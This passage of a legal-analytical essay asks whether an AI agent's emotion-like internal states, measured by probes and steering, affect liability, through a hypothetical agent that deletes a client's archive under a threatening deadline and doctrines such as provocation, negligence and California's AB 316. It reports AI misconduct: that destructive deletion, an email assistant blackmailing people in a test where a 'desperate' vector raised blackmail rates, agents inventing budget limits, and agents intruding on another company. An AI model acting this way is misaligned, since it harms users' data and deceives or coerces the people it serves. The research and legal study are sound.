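If replays show that removing the deadline prevents most deletions, investigators can compare activations from the two sets of runs to see whether desperation fell too. They could then keep the deadline and remove only the rise in desperation. If the deletions also stopped, desperation would probably be part of the explanation. If they continued, the deadline probably worked through something else, such as a mistaken belief that the user had approved the deletion.

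Readings can also help to trace the later effects of a human act. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether things had been "really hard" or "really good" lately. In the model's later layers, the "happy" reading continued to differ through the identical description of the party, and the difference was pronounced just before Claude's reply. A technician's abuse could similarly affect readings taken during ordinary text much later in the job.

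An expert would have to say where in the conversation each reading was taken. Across eight test messages, Sofroniew and colleagues found little relationship between the readings at the end of the user's message and those just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted those during the reply better (r = 0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). A high "angry" reading on the technician's words may simply reflect the technician's anger.

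Internal evidence matters most in a claim against the developer, because investigators can't easily remove a stage of training from a finished model the way they can delete a threat from a prompt. They could retrain the model, which is very expensive, or replay the job with another model, which will differ in many other ways. A cheaper option is to remove the rise in desperation from the original model. This approximates what would have happened if the developer had trained the model to stay calmer, though different training would probably have changed other things as well.

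### Who holds the evidence

Activations take up so much space that companies have little reason to store them routinely. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would produce about 1.3 terabytes of activations over a job of a million tokens, while the text would take up a few megabytes. But anyone with the weights and a complete record of the text can compute the activations again, as the developer did in the running case. The record has to include the standing instructions, the results of every tool and any reasoning that the user never saw, and the model must be unchanged since the job.

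Keeping good text logs is therefore more important than storing activations. In a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically opaque, unlogged and hard to reconstruct, and wants regulators to require a record of every handoff. Each record would show which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. These records would also make replays possible.

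Access to the model's weights is a bigger obstacle. With an open-weight model, the client's own expert could run all the tests. *Gemotions*, for example, repeated Anthropic's emotion-vector method on Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B, using 171,000 stories. With a closed model, an outsider can at best pay for access and replay the job, without seeing the model's activations. Even a replay becomes impossible once the developer retires the model, and a newer version may behave differently.

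A lawsuit gives the client some power to obtain this evidence. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a US federal case can request documents and electronic data from the other, and inspect, test or sample them. The judge can limit requests that are out of proportion to the case and restrict who sees trade secrets. In a dispute over $100,000, a judge might well refuse to make the developer hand over a model's weights, but order it to run agreed replays while the client's expert watches, so that the client gets the results without the weights being exposed.

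A company's duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues, once it should expect a lawsuit. If it then loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

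An injured person should therefore write to the companies quickly and specify what the companies need to keep, including the exact version of the model. After OpenAI's agents intruded on the AI company Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including all materials relating to the unreleased model involved, and warned of penalties for destroying evidence. That wording is broad enough to cover weights and activations, but the attorneys general named neither, and a more specific request would be harder to dispute.

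Outside organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, have tested closed models before release. They did so by agreement with the developer, which an injured customer does not have. A judge could appoint a neutral expert with this kind of experience, but a plaintiff may doubt the neutrality of someone who relies on the laboratory being sued for continued access.

### Getting the evidence admitted

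Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote into the rule that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these criteria.

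Replays of the actual job should do fairly well under this test if the expert can reconstruct the conditions. An expert who used a probe to say that a pattern associated with desperation was active could also rely on published methods. Inferring from a high reading that the pattern caused the deletion is much weaker. The published steering results would support a statement about what such states can do, but applying them to this agent might fail the last criterion.

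A proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the concern is that a party could avoid Rule 702 by presenting the output directly or through an employee who merely ran the program. In the running case, this might happen if the developer submitted a computer-written explanation of the agent's internal state with nobody to defend it. If an expert relied on that explanation, Rule 702 would already apply.

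The committee published the proposal in August 2025, received mixed comments, and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Its revised draft would require notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In June, the committee's parent body also declined to advance the rule and sent it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

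The delay matters little for most evidence about emotion-like states, because a claimant would need an expert to explain a probe anyway. Cost may matter more. According to Proskauer, some critics of the proposal told the committee that requiring technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. Relying on replays and probes would favour them too, because a person who has lost $100,000 could spend much of that sum proving what caused the loss.

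### Inferring fault without opening the model

A court may not need any of this evidence. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without detailed access to the car's data. The EU's new product-liability directive goes further and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases.

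Lior's argument is persuasive when the event is an obvious error that careful design and use would normally have prevented. An agent deleting files it was supposed to copy is a likely example. The software firm's documents might complete the case, since they would show that the agent had permission to delete files and no way to ask for help. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo expects that courts will generally require people suing AI companies to prove negligence. Evidence of negligence often consists of test results, warnings and design decisions, which a jury can understand without knowing about activations.

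When a self-driving car runs a red light, the main suspect is the company responsible for its driving system. It is less clear who is at fault for the deletion of the archive, because the firm, the technician and the developer all contributed to the conditions in which it happened. A court could infer that somebody was at fault and still need the replays to decide whose conduct caused the deletion.

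## How does the law treat emotion when it judges people?

Strong emotion seldom excuses a crime altogether. It can reduce murder to manslaughter or shorten a sentence, but usually only if the person had a good enough reason for feeling it. Anger or fear normally doesn't help someone sued for carelessness. Courts and legislatures made these rules for people, and whether any of them carries over to AI is a separate question.

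### Heat of passion

In 1862 the Michigan Supreme Court heard the appeal of William Maher, who had shot Patrick Hunt in a saloon. Maher offered evidence that he had seen Hunt go into the woods with Maher's wife about half an hour before the shooting. He followed them, then followed Hunt back, and on the way a friend told him that the two had also had sex in the woods the day before. He was sweating and agitated when he entered the saloon. Hunt survived, so Maher was charged with assault with intent to murder, and he was guilty only if killing Hunt would have been murder. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear the evidence of adultery.

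In *Maher v. The People*, Justice Christiancy held that the jury should have heard the evidence of provocation. An intentional killing is manslaughter if the killer acts in the heat of passion, after adequate provocation, and before a reasonable time for cooling off has passed. The killing must also result from the passion rather than from a cruel or reckless character. The passion only has to cloud the killer's reason to the point where an ordinary person might act rashly. If it destroyed reason entirely, the killer would be insane and morally innocent, whereas manslaughter is a serious crime.

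The Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii's *State v. Dumlao* (1986) describes the later common-law test, which has four parts:

1. The provocation would rouse a reasonable person to the heat of passion.
2. It did rouse the defendant.
3. A reasonable person would not have cooled off before the killing.
4. The defendant did not cool off.

The test therefore covers both the defendant's actual state of mind and how an imaginary reasonable person would have felt.

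Judges once decided what counted as adequate provocation. As Berman and Farrell (2011) explain in *Provocation as Partial Justification and Partial Excuse*, by the seventeenth century English law was coming to accept only four kinds: a grossly insulting assault, an attack on a friend or relative, the unlawful imprisonment of an Englishman, and the sight of one's wife committing adultery. The prosecution in Maher's case relied on this tradition to argue that a husband had to catch the couple in the act. Christiancy thought that no list could cover every case and that jurors understood ordinary human nature better than judges did, so juries should normally decide whether provocation was adequate.

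### Extreme mental or emotional disturbance

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on, replaced heat of passion with a broader rule. Under section 210.3(1)(b), a killing that would otherwise be murder is manslaughter if the killer acted under an "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" that has a reasonable explanation or excuse. The jury judges whether the explanation or excuse is reasonable from the viewpoint of a person in the killer's situation, under the circumstances as the killer believed them to be.

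The victim need not have provoked the killer, and the disturbance can be grief or distress as well as anger. No cooling-off rule applies either. The drafters knew that outrage sometimes grows with time, and found it "shocking" that the common law ignored this.

Vidado Dumlao's case shows how broadly the rule can apply. Throughout his ten-year marriage, Dumlao suspected his wife of sleeping with other men, including her brothers. One night, the way one of the brothers looked at him made him suspicious. He later came out of his bedroom with a gun and killed his mother-in-law. He said that another brother had rushed at him with a knife and that the gun went off when he tried to scare the brother, but other witnesses contradicted his account of the attack. A doctor diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and testified that Dumlao had felt a need to counterattack that an ordinary person might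 not have felt.

The older test did not take such peculiarities into account. The Hawaii court ordered a new trial because, under the state's version of the Code's rule, a jury should have had the chance to consider whether Dumlao's disturbance had a reasonable explanation from his point of view, though the court did not say that it did.

The killer's viewpoint isn't decisive, however. In *People v. Casassa*, the New York case from which the Hawaii court took its test, the trial court found the defendant's reaction "so peculiar to him" that it could not count as reasonable, and convicted him of murder. The range between Dumlao's viewpoint and the reasonable person's leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and the Code's drafters deliberately left the word "situation" ambiguous.

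### Loss of control and diminished responsibility

England and Wales abolished the provocation defence in October 2010, after critics complained that it rewarded stereotypically male responses to insults. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* replaced it with the defence of loss of control, which also reduces murder to manslaughter. The new defence requires that the killing resulted from a loss of self-control, that the loss had a "qualifying trigger", and that a person of the defendant's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in the same circumstances.

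The defence has two qualifying triggers, which can operate together. One is fear of serious violence from the victim against the defendant or another identified person. The other is something done or said that created extremely grave circumstances and gave the defendant a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The loss of control need not be sudden, but the defence fails if the defendant acted on a considered desire for revenge. If the thing done or said was sexual infidelity, jurors must disregard that fact. If Hunt had died and Maher were on trial in England today, Maher would therefore need some other trigger to avoid a murder conviction.

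Diminished responsibility is a different defence, for people whose minds were not working normally. The 2009 Act rewrote section 2 of the Homicide Act 1957, which now requires an "abnormality of mental functioning" arising from a recognised medical condition. The abnormality must have substantially impaired the defendant's ability to understand their own conduct, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control. It must also have caused the defendant's conduct in the killing or been a significant factor in causing it. An English lawyer for Dumlao would probably have relied on this defence, because his disorder explains his jealousy much better than anything his victim did.

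The two defences also differ in who bears the burden of proof. If there is enough evidence of loss of control for a jury to consider it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who claims diminished responsibility has to prove it, but only to the lower standard used in civil cases, according to the Law Gazette.

### Emotion in sentencing

These partial defences apply only to murder. For other crimes, emotion mainly affects the sentence, and the Nordic criminal codes allow this for two different reasons. In *Provocation and Diminished Capacity in Nordic Criminal Law*, Rasmussen (2023) found that Denmark, Norway and Sweden each have one rule about the offender's state of mind and another about what provoked it, while Finland combines the two.

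| Country | Mitigation because of the offender's state | Mitigation because of what provoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Strong emotion | Agitation provoked by an unlawful attack or gross insult |
| Norway | Strong emotion that impaired the offender's perception of reality | Justifiable anger |
| Sweden | Emotion that reduced the offender's ability to control their conduct | Another person's manifestly insulting behaviour |
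| Finland | One combined rule: the victim's exceptionally large contribution reduced the offender's ability to obey the law | (same rule) |

The rules about the offender's state could easily cover almost every case. When Norway was considering its version, some of the bodies consulted objected that almost anybody in a fight could claim to have felt strong emotion. The government replied that the rule should apply only if the offender could not be expected to act like an average rational person. In Sweden, the official background to the law gives the example of somebody upset by personal problems who commits a crime that is out of character.

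Rasmussen doubts the assumption that strong emotion takes away people's self-control. People who commit violence in anger tend to do it at home or among friends and seldom at work, which suggests that they have some choice about where they act on their anger. This evidence isn't conclusive, because families also have more to quarrel about than colleagues do. But the pattern makes it hard to accept that an angry person who hits someone could not have held back.

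### Does emotion overwhelm judgement or express it?

*Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law*, a 1996 article by Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum, describes two ways of thinking about emotion. On the mechanistic conception, emotions are surges of feeling that contain no thought, and they reduce blame to the extent that they take away a person's control over their actions. On the evaluative conception, an emotion expresses a judgement about something the person cares about. Fear involves the judgement that something is dangerous, and anger the judgement that somebody has done wrong. Such judgements can be good or bad, so an emotion reduces blame only if we are willing to defend the judgement behind it.

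On the mechanistic conception, a jury would ask how strong Maher's passion was and how much control it left him. His sweating, his haste and the friend's news suggest that his passion was very strong. The adultery matters because it helps explain why, but any other cause that produced the same loss of control would matter just as much.

On the evaluative conception, the jury would ask whether Maher was right to be so angry. Jurors who saw adultery as one of the worst wrongs a man could suffer would be inclined to reduce the crime, while those who thought his wife's affair did not justify such rage would refuse, even if they were certain he had lost control. The English rule on infidelity is easier to explain on this conception, because an affair can produce overwhelming anger whether or not Parliament approves of that anger.

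Kahan and Nussbaum argued that judges describe emotion in mechanistic terms but the law is fundamentally evaluative. Judges speak of shock and unseated reason, yet each doctrine also contains a word such as "adequate" or "reasonable", which lets jurors reserve leniency for emotions they approve of. Kahan cites decisions of Oklahoma's criminal appeals court about men who killed over adultery. The opinions describe loss of control at length, but they also distinguish the man of good character, who deserves sympathy, from the "rounder and libertine", who does not. A libertine can be just as enraged as a faithful husband, so self-control can't explain the distinction.

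Kahan has since come to doubt this account. In *Two Conceptions of Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law* (2012), he called his second thoughts "a qualification bordering on confession of error". He later wrote on the blog that his new view was probably inadequate too, and that the original might have been right. The 1996 distinction is therefore still useful for sorting arguments, but less secure as an explanation of what judges and jurors actually do.

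Another difficulty is that people sometimes act against their better judgement. A man may know that an insult was trivial and that he ought to walk away, and still hit the person who insulted him. Mendlow (2014) argues in *What Temptation Could Not Be* that neither conception can account for this. If so, both leave out a familiar way in which emotion leads people to do wrong.

One can also accept that emotions involve judgements and still object to punishing people for them. Some judgements are like acts, because a person reaches them by deliberating. Others are simply part of having the emotion, such as the sense of danger in a sudden fright. Even an emotion about something in particular draws its force from unconscious habits, memories and dispositions, which nobody can supervise very well and which may act unpredictably. This is a reason for the law to be lenient when a normally decent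 person acts out of character, even though emotions are not blind forces. The Swedish example fits this argument well, as does a remark in Christiancy's opinion that allows for a defendant with an unusual "infirmity of temper" that does not come from wickedness or cruelty.

This objection is strong against treating every emotion as a choice, but weaker against the evaluative conception as a whole. People can often notice that they are becoming angry and do something about it, even if they can't control what made them angry.

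### Excuse or justification?

Lawyers usually divide defences into justifications, which mean the act was not wrongful, and excuses, which mean the act was wrongful but the person is not to blame for it. Killing in self-defence is justified, while killing when insane is excused. Provocation is harder to classify. The defence requires that the killer acted in passion, which looks like an excuse because it concerns the killer's state of mind. But it also requires adequate provocation, which looks more like a justification because it concerns what the victim did.

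Most scholars regard provocation as a partial excuse, meaning that the killing is as wrong as any other but the killer is less to blame. A few regard it as a partial justification, arguing that killing somebody who has gravely wronged you is less wrong than killing somebody who has done nothing. Berman and Farrell argue that a killing should count as manslaughter only if the killing is less wrong and the killer is also less to blame. On their view, Dumlao would probably remain guilty of murder however disturbed he was, because his mother-in-law had done nothing that made killing her less wrong.

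Gardner (2009) argues in *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions* that a person has an excuse for "an unreasonable action in the grip of a reasonable emotion", such as hitting back too hard in justified fury after constant belittling. The act remains unjustified, and someone who acts on an unreasonable emotion has no such excuse.

This only works if an emotion can be reasonable when the action it leads to is not. Gardner uses an example from the philosopher Robert Adams to argue that it can. Jack loves art and spends so long in Chartres cathedral that he misses his dinner and has to drive for hours at night, which he hates. He knows he is staying too long, but he would enjoy the whole visit much less if he cared less about seeing everything. His enthusiasm is worth having even though it leads him to stay too long. Similarly, a disposition to become angry at serious wrongs may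 be good to have, although it sometimes makes a person go too far.

Gardner and Macklem (2004), in *No Provocation without Responsibility*, use this idea to distinguish provocation from diminished responsibility. Someone who pleads provocation offers an intelligible reason for losing their temper and asks to be judged as a rational person, whereas someone who pleads diminished responsibility says their conduct had no such rational explanation because they were ill. Gardner and Macklem therefore oppose merging the two into a defence of extreme emotional disturbance, which they think would give lust, jealousy and hatred the same standing as fear, despair and anger.

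Gardner and Macklem make a good objection to any rule that considers only how strong the disturbance was. The Model Penal Code also requires a reasonable explanation for the disturbance. But that explanation is judged from the killer's own viewpoint, so the Code can accept some of the emotions that Gardner and Macklem want to exclude.

### Fear and desperation

In July 2012, Rebekah Mellon took a handgun from a cabinet in her Phoenix home and shot her husband in the head while he was on the phone. Security cameras recorded her sitting on a couch, smoking and watching him for the 23 minutes it took him to die. The cameras had also recorded him physically abusing her. She said that he had choked her, that the violence had escalated over seven years of marriage, and that he had locked her in the house when she tried to leave. Police reports documented some of the abuse. She pleaded guilty to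 second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced her to twenty years.

Buchhandler-Raphael (2020) argues in *Loss of Self-Control, Dual-Process Theories, and Provocation* that self-defence would probably have failed at trial, because Mellon's husband was unarmed and posed no immediate danger. Provocation would probably have failed too. Arizona defines adequate provocation as something that would deprive a reasonable person of self-control, and a judge who saw the recording would have concluded that Mellon had considerable self-control.

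Buchhandler-Raphael argues that the law bases its idea of lost control on anger, which is often sudden and easy to see. People moved by fear, desperation or hopelessness may look calm, and judges may take that for calculation. A man who flies into a rage because his partner is leaving him fits the provocation doctrine well, although many people would think he deserves less sympathy. In one Arizona case, a court held that a defendant who said he had fired out of fear could not rely on provocation, because the evidence showed he had acted rationally and with purpose.

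Buchhandler-Raphael would replace loss of control with impaired judgement. This draws on psychological theories that distinguish fast, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Strong fear can distort a person's decisions while leaving them able to fetch a gun and aim it, which helps explain why a killer who appeared composed may have been highly emotional. But almost any strong emotion can impair judgement, and psychology can't determine which emotional states deserve sympathy, so the proposal also requires jurors to decide whether the circumstances make leniency appropriate.

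Canadian and English law have drawn similar criticism. Reilly, in *The Heart of the Matter*, compared provocation, self-defence and duress in Canada and found the law's understanding of emotion narrow, inconsistent and biased by gender. In England, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, worried in 2003 that provocation ranked anger above fear, despair and compassion. The 2009 Act partly addressed this concern by adding fear of serious violence as a trigger and by not requiring the loss of control to be sudden. Both changes would help a defendant like Mellon, but she would still have to show that she lost self-control, and the recording would be strong evidence that she didn't.

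Desperation counts for even less when it is not a response to violence or a grave wrong. A shopkeeper who burns down the shop because of unpayable debts has no partial defence under any of the rules above, which apply only when someone has died. In Denmark or Sweden, the shopkeeper's emotional state could reduce the sentence, but only if it was exceptional, since many people who commit crimes are under some pressure. Gardner thinks despair can excuse some wrongs in ordinary morality, although most legal systems recognise only fear and anger.

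### Prior fault

People can be responsible for their own emotional state. Christiancy warned that if any sufficiently violent rage counted, "a bad man might acquire a claim to mitigation" by indulging his temper for years, while a better man who had learned to control himself would have no such claim. This is one reason to measure provocation against the reactions of ordinary people. His warning is also an early statement of prior fault, which means blame for having brought about the condition that would otherwise excuse the act.

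Legal systems differ on how much prior fault makes a defendant lose the defence. According to the Model Penal Code's official commentary, a disturbance does not reduce murder to manslaughter if the killer caused it intentionally, knowingly, recklessly or even negligently, for instance by getting involved in a crime. Under the much narrower English rule, jurors disregard a trigger only if the defendant incited it to have an excuse for violence. Suppose a man taunts a rival for amusement, the rival threatens to stab him, and the man loses control in terror and kills the rival. Starting the quarrel would not by itself lose him the defence in England, but it might under the commentary's approach, since he could have foreseen where the taunts would lead.

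In *The Heat of Passion and Blameworthy Reasons to Be Angry*, Witmer-Rich (2018) extends the idea from actions to beliefs. Witmer-Rich argues that provocation is inadequate if the defendant became angry for a blameworthy reason, meaning one that contradicts the fundamental values of the political community. A white supremacist who flies into a rage on seeing an interracial couple kiss may have lost control completely, but he is responsible for being in that state because his rage came from a belief for which he is to blame.

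In the comparison case, *Regina v. Gibson*, an Aboriginal man killed another for breaking a taboo by talking "men's talk" in front of uninitiated boys. Most people outside the community would not share the killer's anger. Witmer-Rich says he may still have a claim to leniency, because respecting the taboo does not conflict with anyone's fundamental values. The jury can therefore take account of an unusual belief without accepting every belief that produces strong feelings.

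This explains the two cases better than asking what a reasonable person would have felt, since the reasonable person might not have been angry in either. But it works only if the community's values are clear enough to apply. Kahan and Nussbaum had already asked whose ideas of reasonableness should count, and an appeal to "fundamental values" leaves open whose values should count. Starting a quarrel also differs from holding a belief, because people can usually avoid starting a quarrel but may have grown up with the belief.

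All these rules concern the fault of the person who felt the emotion. Somebody else may have caused it, and the killer's partial defence does not protect that person. Under the 2009 Act, when one party to a killing escapes a murder conviction through loss of control, the killing can still be murder for anyone else involved. If Maher's friend had told him about the affair and handed him the pistol to get Hunt killed, the friend could not have used Maher's passion as a defence.

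### Carelessness and sudden emergencies

In a negligence claim, jurors compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person, and strong emotion does not normally lower the standard. The English legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom the Hawaii court quotes in Dumlao's case, pointed out that the reasonable man represents how people ought to behave when courts apply tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but represents how far an ordinary person might fall short of that when they consider provocation.

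The rule goes back at least to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. The defendant had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire, which it did. His lawyers argued that he should not be liable if he had acted to the best of his own judgement. The court refused to make liability depend on each person's judgement. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise disregards emotional disabilities unless the defendant is a child.

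The difference makes sense because criminal and civil cases have different purposes. A criminal court can show mercy to a killer without making anyone else bear a loss. A civil court decides which of two people bears a loss, so if the defendant's panic reduced the damages, the victim would bear more of it. The same reasoning applies even when the defendant hits someone deliberately. In *Lane v. Holloway* (1967), an elderly man insulted his neighbour's wife and threw the first punch, and the neighbour hit back so hard that the man needed surgery. The English Court of Appeal held that the provocation did not reduce the compensation for his injury.

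The nearest exception is the sudden-emergency rule. When somebody faces an unexpected danger that demands a quick response, jurors consider this when deciding whether the response was careful enough. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked and leapt out, and the moving cab injured a mother and her two children on the pavement. The court found that the driver was not negligent.

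The driver was plainly terrified, but the rule protected him because he had a gun behind him and only moments to choose. It would also have protected a calm driver in the same position, but not a driver who panicked at an ordinary traffic jam. The rule is therefore more an application of the usual standard than an exception to it, and for this reason some American courts discourage judges from giving juries a separate instruction about emergencies.

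The rule also does not help people who carelessly created the emergency. If the photo studio's technician in the running case had set the impossible time limit in a panic about an approaching deadline, the panic would not be a defense to a claim that the limit was careless. If the old drive had suddenly begun to fail and would be unreadable within hours, the same limit might have been reasonable, because any careful person would have hurried. But if the studio had ignored months of warnings from the drive, the client could still sue over the delay that left so little time.

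## Can an AI's internal state lessen anyone's blame?

An agent's desperation-like state does not in itself lessen anyone's blame. The rules that reduce punishment for angry or frightened people help the person who had the emotion. In the running case that would be the agent, which nobody can currently sue or prosecute. The software firm can still use evidence of the state, mainly to argue that somebody else caused it or that nobody could have expected it. But those arguments concern what people did and knew, and would work just as well if an ordinary software fault had caused the harm.

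### Whose emotion counts

Suppose the software firm argued, as William Maher did, that the harm was done under the influence of strong emotion. Maher asked for leniency because of his own emotion, whereas the firm would be asking for it because of something that happened inside its agent. The firm also wrote a threat that may have helped to produce that internal state.

The agent can't ask for leniency either. It is not a legal person, so there is no conviction or sentence to reduce.

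The client's claim for compensation would stay the same, because compensation normally depends on the size of the loss. A slightly careless firm owes as much for a $100,000 archive as a grossly careless one.

### Punitive damages and shares of fault

Blame does affect the amount of damages in two situations. The first is punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish the defendant. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved.

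The firm's managers could say that they did not know a threat might affect an agent this way. If true, that is a good answer to an accusation of conscious disregard. A firm whose copying software had an unknown bug could give the same answer, so the defense rests on the managers' ignorance rather than on the agent's desperation. But if the managers had seen desperation readings rise before deletions on earlier jobs and had kept the threat anyway, those readings would help prove that they knowingly ignored a risk.

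The second situation is dividing fault among several parties. The firm could argue that the technician's deadline and abuse raised the agent's desperation, so the studio should bear more of the loss. The argument might succeed, but only because of the technician's conduct. A jury shouldn't assign the agent a share of the fault, since the agent has no money. If the jury assigned it 40% and each party paid only its own share, the client would go without $40,000.

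### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

An earlier version of the bill contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence about causation or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its analysis of that version, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could present evidence in rebuttal. In September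 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* floor analysis. The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that "any other person or entity" was at fault.

The table applies the final text to arguments that the software firm might make.

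| The firm's argument | Probable result under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent became desperate and deleted the files of its own accord | Barred |
| The technician's impossible deadline led to the deletion | Allowed, as evidence of causation and of the studio's fault |
| Nobody could have foreseen that a threat would have this effect | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The agent would have deleted the files even without the threat | Probably allowed, as evidence about causation |

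The last argument is close to the first. A firm that says its agent would have done the damage whatever the firm did is denying that its own conduct was a but-for cause, which the law permits, but it is also very nearly saying that the agent acted autonomously. The statute defines "artificial intelligence" but not "autonomously", so judges will have to draw the line between the two arguments. They will probably look at whether the firm offers evidence about its own conduct, such as replays without the threat, or only blames the agent. A smaller problem is that a defendant could claim the word "entity" covers the agent. A court should reject that reading, because it would bring back the barred autonomy defence by assigning the agent a share of the fault.

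The ban may matter less than it seems. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the barred defence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but acknowledged that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The committee's example of a failed attempt was a Canadian dispute over an airline ticket. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

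In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often misattributed to the airline, including in the California committee's analysis. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

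The decision is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today notes is not a court. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, which is a much simpler case than an agent that deletes files after hours of failed attempts. Still, the same reasoning applies to the agent. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and found that it had not. He did not ask why the chatbot went wrong, so a high desperation reading would not have changed the question he had to decide.

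### Does an AI need intentions?

Some legal rules depend on the actor's state of mind, which makes them harder to apply to an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape such rules by using programs that have no intentions in the human sense. They propose that courts apply objective standards, which disregard what the actor was thinking. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. In practice, the people and companies behind the AI would have to meet these standards.

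Ayres and Balkin's best example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin point out that this reason doesn't apply to a language model, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They would treat a false statement by a model more like an injury from a badly designed product.

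The same reasoning counts against treating emotion as a mitigating factor. Courts are lenient with people who act in the heat of passion partly because ordinary people sometimes lose their tempers, and it would be harsh to ignore that when punishing them. A company that sells an agent has no comparable weakness. Courts also already disregard most emotion when they judge people by an objective standard, as in negligence.

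Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to insist that AI can't have intentions. They argue that the law has always used intent to assign responsibility more than to describe someone's state of mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose after considering five factors: how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

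Researchers tested persistence by asking an agent to build a working server while they interfered, for example by removing software it needed or corrupting its configuration. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, and when it gave up, it said openly that the environment had blocked it. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated software licences and invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. These results support the modest claim that agents behave in ways from which courts would infer purpose in a person. They provide little evidence of how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

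Even if an agent behaves as if it felt passion, this argument doesn't give a court reason to attribute passion to it and reduce the software firm's blame. Gervais and Nay attribute intention to an agent that behaves as if it had one so that the company behind it can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the agent's independence. Attributing passion would let the company do that. Refusing to attribute it wouldn't be unfair to companies that use AI, since a company doesn't owe less compensation when a human employee loses control either.

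### The blackmail test as a criminal trial

If a court could try a model, could the model qualify for mitigation? Suppose the defendant is Alex, the email assistant from the blackmail test. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 5% of a typical activation, the rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72%. Subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. By the formula for the probability of causation, at least 1 − 22/72, or 69%, of the blackmail in the runs with added desperation would not have happened without it.

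The mechanistic conception excuses people to the extent that emotion takes away their control, so this is a promising start for Alex. But a higher rate doesn't prove a loss of control. Offering people money also makes them more likely to commit crimes, yet a bribe doesn't excuse them. Alex would have to show that desperation left it less able to respond to reasons for stopping. Researchers could test this by repeating the steered runs with such a reason added, for instance a message saying that the company would reconsider the replacement if Alex asked. If the blackmail stopped, that would show Alex had kept a good deal of control.

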